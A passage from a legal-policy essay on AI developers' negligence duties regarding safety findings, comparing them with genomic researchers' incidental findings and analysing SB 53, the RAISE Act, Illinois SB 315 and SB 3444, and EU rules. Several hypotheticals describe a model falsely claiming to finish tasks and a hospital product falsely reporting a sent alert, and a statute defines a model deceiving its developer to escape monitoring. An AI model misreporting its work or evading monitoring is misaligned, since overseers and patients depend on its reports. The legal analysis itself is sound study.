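A genomic researcher does not create the risk from a participant's genetic variant, which was there before anyone sequenced it, whereas a developer that releases a model does create the risks the model poses. Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes a duty of reasonable care. Under section 37, people ordinarily owe no duty over risks they did not create, even if they could help.

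The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Bell v. Grow With Me Childcare & Preschool* (2018) shows how courts tell the two apart. A couple hired a nanny who killed their baby. Two childcare centres had employed her before, and co-workers at both had seen her mistreat children, but neither centre had reported her. The court held that the centres owed the baby no duty. It wrote that one way to decide such cases is to ask whether the same risk would have existed without the defendant's conduct.

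Arnold would still have had the variant and received the same anaesthetic without Ames's study, but a user would not have received the dangerous answer without the developer's model. If a competitor's chatbot would have told her the same thing, that may matter to causation, but it should not remove the developer's duty, since a speeding driver still owes care to pedestrians even when other drivers are speeding too.

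Under *Bell*, the defendant must have created the risk by doing something, but the carelessness can be a failure to act. A developer that releases a model and then ignores a warning from its own staff fits this rule, but a genomic researcher who keeps quiet does not, because the researcher has only failed to act.

According to an article on Lawfare, a legal website, a company has a general duty, independent of any contract, to avoid causing physical injury or property damage to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Arizona's courts, however, do not presume a duty. A plaintiff there must show that one arises from a recognised relationship or from public policy, so a developer could still contest whether it owed a duty.

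A developer can owe a duty of care without being liable. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and someone then gets past its safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. He thinks the company would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because courts look at breach narrowly. They ask whether a driver drove carefully, not whether she needed such a large car. Developers in general have not managed to remove the weakness in his example. A plaintiff would have a better case if staff had found a particular flaw that they could fix in a few days.

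### Participants and the public

Because genomic researchers do not create the danger, a participant usually has to base a claim of duty on their relationship. Wolf and Green describe Richardson and Belsky's argument that people who join a study entrust the researcher with some access to their bodies and private medical information. In return, the argument goes, the researcher owes them a duty of care that is less than a doctor's but more than a stranger's.

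One court has accepted something similar. *Incorporating Cost into the Return of Incidental Findings Calculus* (Scholtes, 2016) describes *Blaz v. Michael Reese Hospital* (1999), in which a man who had received X-ray treatment as a child sued a doctor for not warning him that it could cause tumours. The doctor had never treated him but had led a study of the treatment's connection with tumours. Almost twenty years after the study, the man developed neural tumours. A federal trial court in Illinois held that the doctor owed him a duty, because the harm was foreseeable, a warning would have been a small burden, and the man could not have found out for himself. The facts were unusually good for the plaintiff, since he had taken part in the study and it concerned the risk that injured him.

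A member of the public who is physically injured does not need a relationship of this kind with an AI developer. But the developer's relationship with the people at risk affects what it can do for them. A company that runs a chatbot has its users' accounts and can show them a notice. A company that lets anyone download its model may not know who is using it, much as Dr Bell did not know who Betsy was. If a criminal uses the model to attack a stranger's computer, a warning would probably not help the stranger even if she received one.

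Developers can also protect people without telling them anything, by retraining a model, blocking certain requests or withdrawing the model. A genomic researcher cannot repair a participant's genome, so the main help she can offer is information. The genomic debate was about disclosure, but in a negligence case against a developer, whether it fixed the problem would often matter more.

### Which findings count

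Advisory bodies in genomics settled on validity, severity and actionability as the tests for returning a result. Each works differently for a safety finding.

Pike and colleagues cite a common definition of analytic validity as how accurately and reliably a test measures a variant. A participant either has a variant or does not, so a second test should agree with the first. An AI model, however, may usually answer a question safely but occasionally answer it dangerously. If it gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 times, a team that asks the question 300 times has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999 to the power of 300). If a million users ask it, about 1,000 will get the dangerous answer. A single bad answer can therefore point to a real problem even if a colleague cannot reproduce it.

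Geneticists also disagreed about how certain a result had to be before a researcher could pass it on. Some wanted to return only results that met the standards of clinical laboratories. Wolf and Green reply that a research result should prompt a doctor to repeat the test, not replace the doctor's evaluation. In their view, American rules allow a researcher to return an unconfirmed result with a clear warning not to use it for diagnosis or treatment. A safety team could similarly pass an unconfirmed observation, labelled as such, to the staff who run the product.

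In judging severity, geneticists considered how badly a disease would affect the participant and perhaps her children, while a developer has to consider everyone exposed to the model. Few geneticists would report a variant that raised one person's risk of serious illness by 1 in 100,000. If a chatbot with 100 million users posed the same risk to each of them, it would seriously harm about 1,000 people.

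The genomic and AI cases differ most in actionability. In 2010 a working group of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute defined an actionable finding as one for which established treatment, prevention or other available steps might change the course of the disease. Cal's Alzheimer's gene fails this test because no treatment could have helped him. With an AI hazard, the people at risk may be unable to act while the developer can. Users can do little with the knowledge that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, and the details might help people who want to make one. But the developer can block such requests or delay the release. Since a developer can hold back any model it has not yet released, it can act on nearly every serious finding before release. The test that excused researchers from reporting untreatable diseases would therefore rarely excuse a developer from acting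 on a hazard, though it may help the company decide whom to tell.

### What the injured person would have done

Pike and colleagues explain that when a participant sues over a withheld result, the court asks either what she would have done if told or what a reasonable person would have done, depending on the state. A researcher could argue that this participant would have ignored the information. Wolf and Green report that some participants turn down their results or never respond to the phone call or letter offering them.

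Plaintiffs in product cases sometimes avoid this problem through the heeding presumption, under which a court assumes that the user would have followed a proper warning. *Are My Warnings Enough?* (Jacobson, 2022) counts sixteen states that expressly recognise the presumption, some only in limited circumstances. The others have rejected it or not settled the question. The presumption could help someone who sues a chatbot company for failing to warn her, if the court treats the chatbot as a product.

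Many people injured by AI will not have to prove what they would have done with a warning, because they can argue that the developer should have repaired the model. They must then show that the repair would have worked. If the best available repair would have removed 40% of a model's dangerous answers, there is a 40% chance that it would have removed the one that injured a particular user. Under the ordinary rule she recovers nothing, just as Betsy's family would, unless the court extends the loss-of-chance doctrine to AI. If the repair would have removed 60%, she can recover in full.

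Unlike a researcher, an AI developer usually cannot argue that the injured person would have been no better off without its involvement, unless she would have received the same bad advice elsewhere.

### Consent forms and safety frameworks

Pike and colleagues proposed that a researcher should satisfy her legal duty if she follows a consent form that states which findings she will return. For an AI developer, the natural counterpart seems to be a safety framework, which could list the hazards the developer will disclose, to whom and how soon. But the framework would protect the developer much less than the consent form would protect the researcher.

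Participants receive a consent form before joining and can refuse to sign it, and a review board must approve the researcher's policy. Developers write their own frameworks and can change them, and most of the people at risk never read them. A more basic difference is that the developer's duty does not depend on what it has agreed to do. The Lawfare article notes that a contract can sometimes limit the general duty of care, so a developer's terms of use might restrict claims by its customers, but they would not bind a stranger who never accepted them.

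UK Biobank decided not to return any genomic results, although it has genetic data on nearly half a million people. Such a policy could protect a research project under Pike and colleagues' proposal. But an AI developer that announced it would never act on hazards in its released models would still owe the public reasonable care, and the announcement would hurt its defense before a jury.

So a framework can add to a developer's obligations, through an undertaking or consumer law, but it can do little to reduce them. A developer could still use its framework to explain how to interpret its silence, as Geisinger does for its participants. If a developer promised to publish every serious hazard within thirty days, outsiders would have some reason to be reassured when it published nothing. Without such a promise, they cannot tell whether the company found no hazards or found some and did not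 disclose them.

### A dangerous dose from a released model

Suppose a researcher at an AI company is studying whether its chatbot flatters users. While reading transcripts, she notices that the chatbot sometimes recommends an adult dose of a common painkiller when parents ask about small children. Her study is not about doses, so she makes a note and carries on. A month later a father follows the chatbot's advice, and his daughter suffers liver damage.

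The company would probably be liable. The finding was as incidental as Ames's, but the company already owed users reasonable care because it had released the model. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. The company might argue that the note never reached anyone who could fix the problem, but a jury could find the company careless for having no way to pass on such notes. A temporary instruction telling the chatbot to refer parents to a pharmacist would have been a small burden compared with the danger to children. The company would have a better defence if the injury had happened two days after the discovery instead of a month.

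It might also owe a warning to parents who had already received a wrong dose. Most states now require manufacturers to warn users about some dangers that come to light after a sale. Massachusetts's highest court adopted this rule in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), a case about a snow blower. Under the Restatement provision that the court followed, the duty applies when:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk;
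- it can identify the users, who are probably unaware of the risk;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble.

A chatbot company that has kept its logs can probably search them for parents who asked about doses and message those parents, whereas a company that sold snow blowers decades ago may not know who owns them now.

This rule applies to products. Another Lawfare article argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale, though it concedes that AI fits the traditional idea of a product poorly. If a court decided that AI was not a product, the father could still sue for negligence.

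The injured person might not need the researcher's note if courts adopted a rule that Ramakrishnan proposes. Under that rule, when a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, he could take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless. The note would then matter mainly to punitive damages. No such rule protects research participants, and it would not suit them, because a researcher's silence about a disease is not a product malfunction.

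### A hazard in a model that is never released

Suppose another team trains a small experimental model to study how models learn from feedback. The model learns to claim that it has finished tasks it never attempted. The team deletes it and publishes nothing.

The company is not liable, because the model harmed nobody. It could have been liable if its carelessness had let someone steal the model and do damage with it, or if it had put the model in charge of important systems and somebody had been hurt.

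The finding could still matter in a later lawsuit. Suppose the company uses the same training method for a product that hospitals buy, and the product tells a nurse that it has sent an urgent alert when it has not. A patient harmed as a result could use the experiment to argue that the company should have foreseen the failure. The company might reply that results from small models often do not hold for large ones, and the patient would need an expert to explain why this one did. The company's duty to the patient would come from selling the product, and the experiment would be evidence of carelessness.

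Suppose a competitor used the training method and sold the product. The company that ran the experiment could have prevented the injury by publishing its result, but it did not create the danger to the competitor's customers, so under the ordinary rule it would owe the patient nothing. The answer might change if the company had released the method for others to use, because the patient could then argue that it had helped create the risk.

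A developer most resembles a genomic researcher when it holds information that would help people it has not endangered. No general duty requires it to share that information. Much safety research could produce information of this kind, since what a team learns from one model may apply to other companies' models.

### A hazard in a competitor's model

Suppose a company tests a competitor's chatbot against its own and finds that the competitor's recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. The company tells nobody, and a hotel cleaner follows the advice and dies.

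The company that ran the test would almost certainly not be liable to her family, although one email to the competitor might have saved her. The California Courts of Appeal (1988) stated the general rule that someone who did not create a danger is ordinarily not liable for failing to help, even if the danger is great and rescue would be easy. *Bell* is even closer to this case, because the childcare centres, like the company, had seen signs that somebody else was dangerous and had no connection with the eventual victim, a baby. The baby's parents pointed to a Nebraska statute requiring anyone with reasonable cause to suspect child abuse to report it, but the Nebraska Supreme Court still found no duty. A law requiring developers to report one another's hazards to the government might therefore not, by itself, let victims sue over a failure to report.

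The testing company is in a stronger legal position than a genomic researcher. The researcher has received blood or data from the person who later falls ill, while the company has had no dealings with the cleaner. The company would lose this advantage if it built its own product on the competitor's model, because it would then expose its own users to the danger. It might also take on a duty if it agreed to tell other developers about hazards and they relied on that agreement.

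The company may even see a legal risk in publishing a warning. If the warning turned out to be wrong, the competitor might sue over the damage to its business, much as patients have sued over false alarms in genetics. Telling the competitor privately would avoid most of that risk.

### How expectations could affect developers

The genomic case does show that guidance and habit can change what people expect long before courts impose a legal duty. Wolf and Green trace the idea of returning results to participants to 1980, when Reilly argued that review boards should ask researchers to identify findings important enough to require immediate disclosure. The National Institutes of Health began funding research on the subject in 2005. In 2018 a committee of the National Academies recommended that researchers routinely consider whether and how to return results, and the revised Common Rule took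 effect. By then surveys showed that participants overwhelmingly expected researchers to offer them their results, but American courts had still not established a general duty to return them.

Researchers began using the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics' clinical list partly because it saved them from writing their own. If one AI developer published a clear list of hazards that it would always report, others might copy it for the same reason, and users, customers and governments might come to expect all developers to report those hazards. Expectations may form differently in AI, though, because developers write much of their own guidance, whereas a good deal of the guidance in genomics came from commissions and professional bodies with less to lose from a demanding standard.

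Genomic researchers were protected by the weakness of their legal duty to participants, but developers of released models do not have that protection. A participant who sued a researcher in 2014 would have needed guidelines or customary practice to help show both that the researcher owed her a duty and that a careful researcher would have disclosed the finding. Someone physically injured by a released model generally needs them only to show what a careful developer would have done. Guidance on handling safety findings could therefore affect lawsuits against developers sooner than similar guidance affected lawsuits against researchers. Research participants have seldom won, but that is weak evidence that developers will avoid liability.

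AI cases may also reach court much faster than genomic ones. A genetic risk can take decades to become a disease, which gave researchers and their advisers time to settle on a practice before many participants had a reason to sue. Wrong dosage advice from a chatbot can injure someone the same day, and people are already suing over chatbots. Judges and juries may have to decide what a careful developer does with a safety finding before developers have settled on a practice.

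## Laws that give safety frameworks a fixed legal effect

Legislators do not have to wait for courts to decide how much a safety framework counts for in a lawsuit. They can fix its effect by statute, and they have four main ways of doing it:

- A duty to publish and follow: the developer must publish a framework and keep to it, and the state can fine it if it does not.
- Negligence per se: a court treats breaking a safety statute as careless in itself, so the jury no longer weighs the risk against the cost of avoiding it.
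- Evidence or a presumption of care: obeying a statute or following a recognised standard counts in the developer's favour. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.
- A safe harbor: a developer that meets stated conditions is not liable, even if the plaintiff could prove that it was careless.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Illinois also considered a bill to give developers a safe harbor from liability for the worst disasters AI could cause, and OpenAI supported it for a time.

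### Three state laws

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Legislators have therefore made some of the companies' voluntary practices compulsory, without any court having to rule that they are the standard of care.

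The other two states modeled their laws on California's, enacted in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, places the main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

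The developer must "write, implement, [and] comply with" its framework, so breaking a promise in it is unlawful. But the statute prescribes only the topics the framework must cover, and the developer decides what to say about them. Setting a very high threshold for danger therefore doesn't put a developer out of compliance. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

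SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception, so a state can more easily sue over false reassurance under that law.

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill. AI Frontiers' opinion article *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described possible fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature to align the act with California's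 law, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements, so New York's rules may expand without a new statute.

Illinois went further on checking. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that Illinois is the first state to require independent annual audits. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act had contained outside evaluation requirements, CSIS found, but legislators removed them. The three laws compare as follows:

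| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
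| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can seek the fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Private right to sue for a violation | No express clause | Expressly none | Expressly none |
| Liability under other laws | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

The incident deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident," which all three states define narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack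 on Hugging Face injured nobody, which helps explain why, according to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose it.

Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result, and it must show the auditor unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with a lax framework could pass.

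The audit could still matter in private lawsuits. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The state's unredacted copies are exempt from public records requests, but that exemption does not prevent a court from ordering the developer to give its own copy to a plaintiff.

### Does breaking a framework prove negligence?

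Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, someone who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. The usual example is a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The jury does not consider whether stopping was worth the delay, because the legislature has already decided that it was.

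The strength of this rule varies by state. California's Evidence Code creates a presumption of carelessness, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it acted as a careful person trying to obey the law would have. New York courts generally treat the breach of a state safety statute as negligence per se. Illinois courts treat it only as evidence of negligence, though that evidence can be enough to support a verdict.

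These rules give plaintiffs a new argument against a developer that promises four weeks of testing and does two. Under *Wright*, the company's promise is only evidence of what reasonable care required. But SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a plaintiff in California could argue that the shorter test broke the law.

This argument would do little for most plaintiffs because the framework SB 53 requires deals with catastrophic risk. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of medicine to one user, that would not be the type of accident the statute was meant to prevent. If a model helped design a weapon that killed sixty people, a victim's family would have a much better case.

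Even that family might not persuade a court to apply negligence per se. Courts defer to traffic laws because a legislature has weighed the danger and chosen a rule, whereas under SB 53 the company writes the rule itself. The developer would also cite the legislature's stated intent "to create more transparency" and the concern in *Wright* that penalising ambitious promises leads companies to make smaller ones. A court would probably let the jury consider the violation only as evidence of carelessness.

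The clauses denying a private right to sue do not settle whether a plaintiff may rely on negligence per se. A private right of action lets a victim sue because the defendant broke the statute. A plaintiff who relies on negligence per se sues for ordinary negligence and uses the statute to prove breach, but must still prove duty, causation and damage. New York and Illinois have ruled out suits under the statute itself while preserving existing rights and remedies, which arguably leaves negligence claims intact. In cases about other statutes, courts have disagreed over whether a plaintiff may use negligence per se when the legislature chose not to let her sue directly.

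Only California's Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, but the statute has no clause denying a private right to sue. California courts have let private plaintiffs base Unfair Competition Law claims on statutes that gave them no right to sue, so someone who lost money or property through a violation of SB 53 could bring the same kind of claim.

A plaintiff might also cite the findings at the start of the California and New York laws, which say that the major developers have made creating, using and publishing frameworks an "industry best practice". The findings would help against a large developer that had no framework, but not much in a dispute over what a framework should contain.

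### Why obeying a statute does not prove reasonable care

Under section 16 of the Restatement, compliance with a statute is evidence that the defendant was careful, but a jury can still find that it should have done more. For example, a railway that puts up the warning sign the law requires at every crossing may still be careless if it does not install a bell at a crossing hidden behind a bend. Legislators usually set a minimum for ordinary cases and cannot foresee every unusual one. The defendant is protected from such a finding only if the extra precaution would itself have been illegal.

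Compliance is stronger evidence of reasonable care when the legislature considered the particular danger. If a statute required developers to run a specific test for knowledge of biological weapons, a jury might hesitate to say that a developer should have run a different one. SB 53 specifies no test, so complying with it shows that a developer published a plan and followed it, but shows little about whether the plan was good.

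All three states explicitly provide that the new duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them. A developer that has passed its Illinois audit can therefore still be negligent. New York also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so the developer can still raise the usual defence that a criminal user was to blame.

### Defences for companies that follow recognised standards

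Other states have offered companies legal benefits for following voluntary standards. Fryc describes a Washington bill, HB 2157, under which companies would be presumed to comply with the bill if they follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or the international standard ISO 42001.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. It gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's framework or another recognised one. Fryc summarises the provision he cites more broadly, as protection for companies that comply with such a framework. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, so the defence does not apply when an injured person sues for negligence.

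Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, required companies using such systems to run a risk management programme based on a recognised framework. It also gave companies that followed one a defence against the state's Attorney General. The state's AI policy working group later proposed a revision that removed every mention of outside standards, and with them the basis of the defence. The legislature replaced the act in 2026, so companies that had adopted NIST's framework mainly for this protection gained little from doing so.

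Some bills would protect developers from claims by injured people as well as by the state. One is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, introduced in February. Fryc lists it with similar bills in Maryland and Vermont. To qualify for the Illinois bill's safe harbor, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and give the state Attorney General a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and the results of attempts to break it.

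These bills would considerably change the law on custom. Under *Hooper*, a court can find that a whole industry has been careless, but a safe harbor tied to industry practice could let a developer escape a product liability claim by doing what its competitors did, even if they were all doing too little.

### Illinois and the shield for catastrophes

The most controversial safe harbor was Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026. Cutinello describes it in The Daily Line as an OpenAI initiative. The bill covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

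Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety protocol on its website and adhered to it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

A developer had to publish documents and follow its protocol until release, although news reports often said that publishing was enough. A company that promised to watch for dangerous use after release, and carelessly failed to, could have kept its protection. The protocol could be a "high-level summary" with redactions, and nobody had to audit it. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, if it had produced a similar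 protocol.

Because the shield applied only to very large harms, a developer could have owed less when its model injured more people. If damages were $5 million a person, a developer whose carelessness let a model seriously injure 99 people would owe $495 million, while one whose model injured 100 would owe nothing.

The shield would also have weakened the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. Leaving it out is negligent under Learned Hand's test, because it costs less than the $4 million expected loss it prevents (0.2% × $2 billion). Under SB 3444, a developer that left it out would save $3 million and owe the victims nothing unless a court found the omission reckless.

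OpenAI publicly supported the bill in April. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified in favour and warned against inconsistent state rules, according to PPC Land (2026). A spokesperson said that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) called the bill's requirements a "very low" bar and thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Cunningham said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief.

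OpenAI changed its position in May, when Niedermeyer told the state Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with national standards, and had been silent on the safe harbor. Her account is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 required publication only as a condition of the safe harbor, and it contained almost nothing else.

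OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that legislators, who announced the bill on 13 May, wanted it to establish a "de facto" national standard, as industry lobbyists had urged. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires the audit that SB 3444 lacked and omits its shield.

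### Ball's proposal for certified standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, has proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government body would license several private organisations to write safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one, which would audit it about once a year. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over customers' misuse of its model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and a developer that stopped meeting the standards could lose it. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation it found negligent, and every developer that organisation had certified would lose protection.

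Ball compares AI companies to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate people defrauded over the phone. The comparison is strongest for general tools that add little to a crime. It is weaker for a model that gives a criminal new skills, which a telephone line does not do.

Ball would keep developers liable when a model escapes their control or causes harm while they are using it themselves, whereas SB 3444 expressly covered some crimes by models acting alone. He also suggests that protection could end above a threshold, such as $500 million of damage, or weaken there to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. SB 3444, by contrast, protected developers only above its thresholds. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would likewise have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards.

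The best argument for letting a safety framework limit liability is that developers would have a reason to write it well. At present, a developer that makes precise promises gives plaintiffs material to use against it that a vaguer competitor does not. If precise promises limited liability, lawyers would have a reason to ask for them. Developers would also know what they had to do before they released a model, instead of learning it years later from a jury that knows the outcome.

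The best argument against a safe harbor is that the people at risk have no part in the bargain. A developer would agree to certain precautions, and strangers would lose the right to compensation if those precautions proved too weak. Once a developer had done what the document required, it would gain little in court from doing more, even if its own staff found a cheap way to prevent a new danger. Section 16 of the Restatement lets juries require such precautions. A safe harbor prevents this unless the omission is reckless or grossly negligent.

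The effect of such a law therefore depends largely on who writes the document and who checks it. SB 3444 let the company write its own and required no outside check. Ball's certifiers would be independent of developers, who would choose among them and might in some cases pick the most lenient. The risk of losing protection if the certifier lost its licence would discourage this. But the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose several large companies to lawsuits at once. Certifiers would have a stronger reason to be strict if they had to put up money that they would lose after a serious failure.

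Critics of SB 3444 preferred other ways of handling very large losses. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that the state could require AI companies to carry insurance, which would push insurers to estimate the risks. Nuclear operators, sometimes cited as a precedent for limited liability, are strictly liable and pay into insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Weil added that the nuclear arrangement works alongside detailed regulation, and that experts do not yet agree on what the equivalent rules for AI would be.

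### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted a liability law for AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. This would settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question American courts have answered inconsistently.

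The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer in December 2026, according to Transformer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so it would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would not override stronger state laws, and most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

Federal law could also override some of these state laws. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and March 2026 White House recommendations that Congress override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Injured people might still be able to sue for negligence, depending on the wording of the federal law, since Congress can displace state AI regulations while leaving general tort law in place.

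### The European Union

European law treats safety frameworks and compensation separately. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that has not signed, such as Meta, must prove compliance by other adequate means and may receive more requests for information. The code therefore works much like a presumption of compliance, but only in dealings with the regulator, which gained power to enforce the rules in August 2026.

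The code requires reports on a wider range of incidents than the American laws do. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. A cybersecurity breach that injures nobody could therefore be reportable under the code, though not under the main categories of SB 53.

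Compensation comes mostly from the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As in American products liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

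In such a claim, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. This presumption is close to negligence per se, but the manufacturer can rebut it. The claimant might argue that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are such requirements, but courts have not settled the point, and the code itself is voluntary. Obeying safety rules excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, a limit that closely resembles section 16 of the Restatement.

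The directive also discourages developers from withholding their records. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, its product is presumed defective. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claimants in a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims against developers in Europe still depend on each country's own law.

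## How liability changes what a company chooses to find out

A developer can fix a hazard only after somebody finds it, so it has to decide how hard to look before it chooses precautions. The new statutes leave much of that decision to the company. SB 53, for example, does not specify any test.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) sets out the standard economic theory of liability, in which a company tries to minimise the cost of its precautions plus the damages it expects to pay.

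### A study that costs $1 million

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden hazard that would do $100 million of harm. A study costing $1 million would find the hazard if it exists. The developer could then spend $10 million on a fix that would cut the harm to $10 million. Without the study, nobody would know what to fix.

If the company skips the study, society's expected loss is $20 million (20% × $100 million). If it does the study, the expected loss is $5 million, which is $1 million for the study plus a 20% chance of losing $20 million to the fix and the remaining harm. The study is therefore well worth doing for society, but the company's own costs depend on the liability rule.

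Under a rule of actual knowledge, courts judge negligence only by what the company knew. A company that skips the study does not know of any hazard, so it is not negligent for failing to fix one and pays nothing. A company that does the study pays $1 million for it and has a 20% chance of having to pay for the fix, for an expected total of $3 million. Once it has made the fix, it has taken reasonable care, and the victims bear any remaining harm. Skipping the study therefore saves the company $3 million on average but raises the expected harm to victims from $2 million to $20 million.

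Under a rule of constructive knowledge, courts treat a company as knowing what it should have found out. A reasonable company would spend $1 million on a study that prevents so much harm, so skipping the study is careless and costs the company $20 million on average. Doing the study still costs $3 million in total. Even if a court made the company pay only for the $90 million of harm that the study and fix would have prevented, skipping the study would cost $18 million on average, and the company would still do it.

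Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's.

| Expected cost | Skip the study | Do the study |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $20 million | $5 million |
| To the company, actual knowledge | $0 | $3 million |
| To the company, constructive knowledge | $20 million | $3 million |
| To the company, strict liability | $20 million | $5 million |

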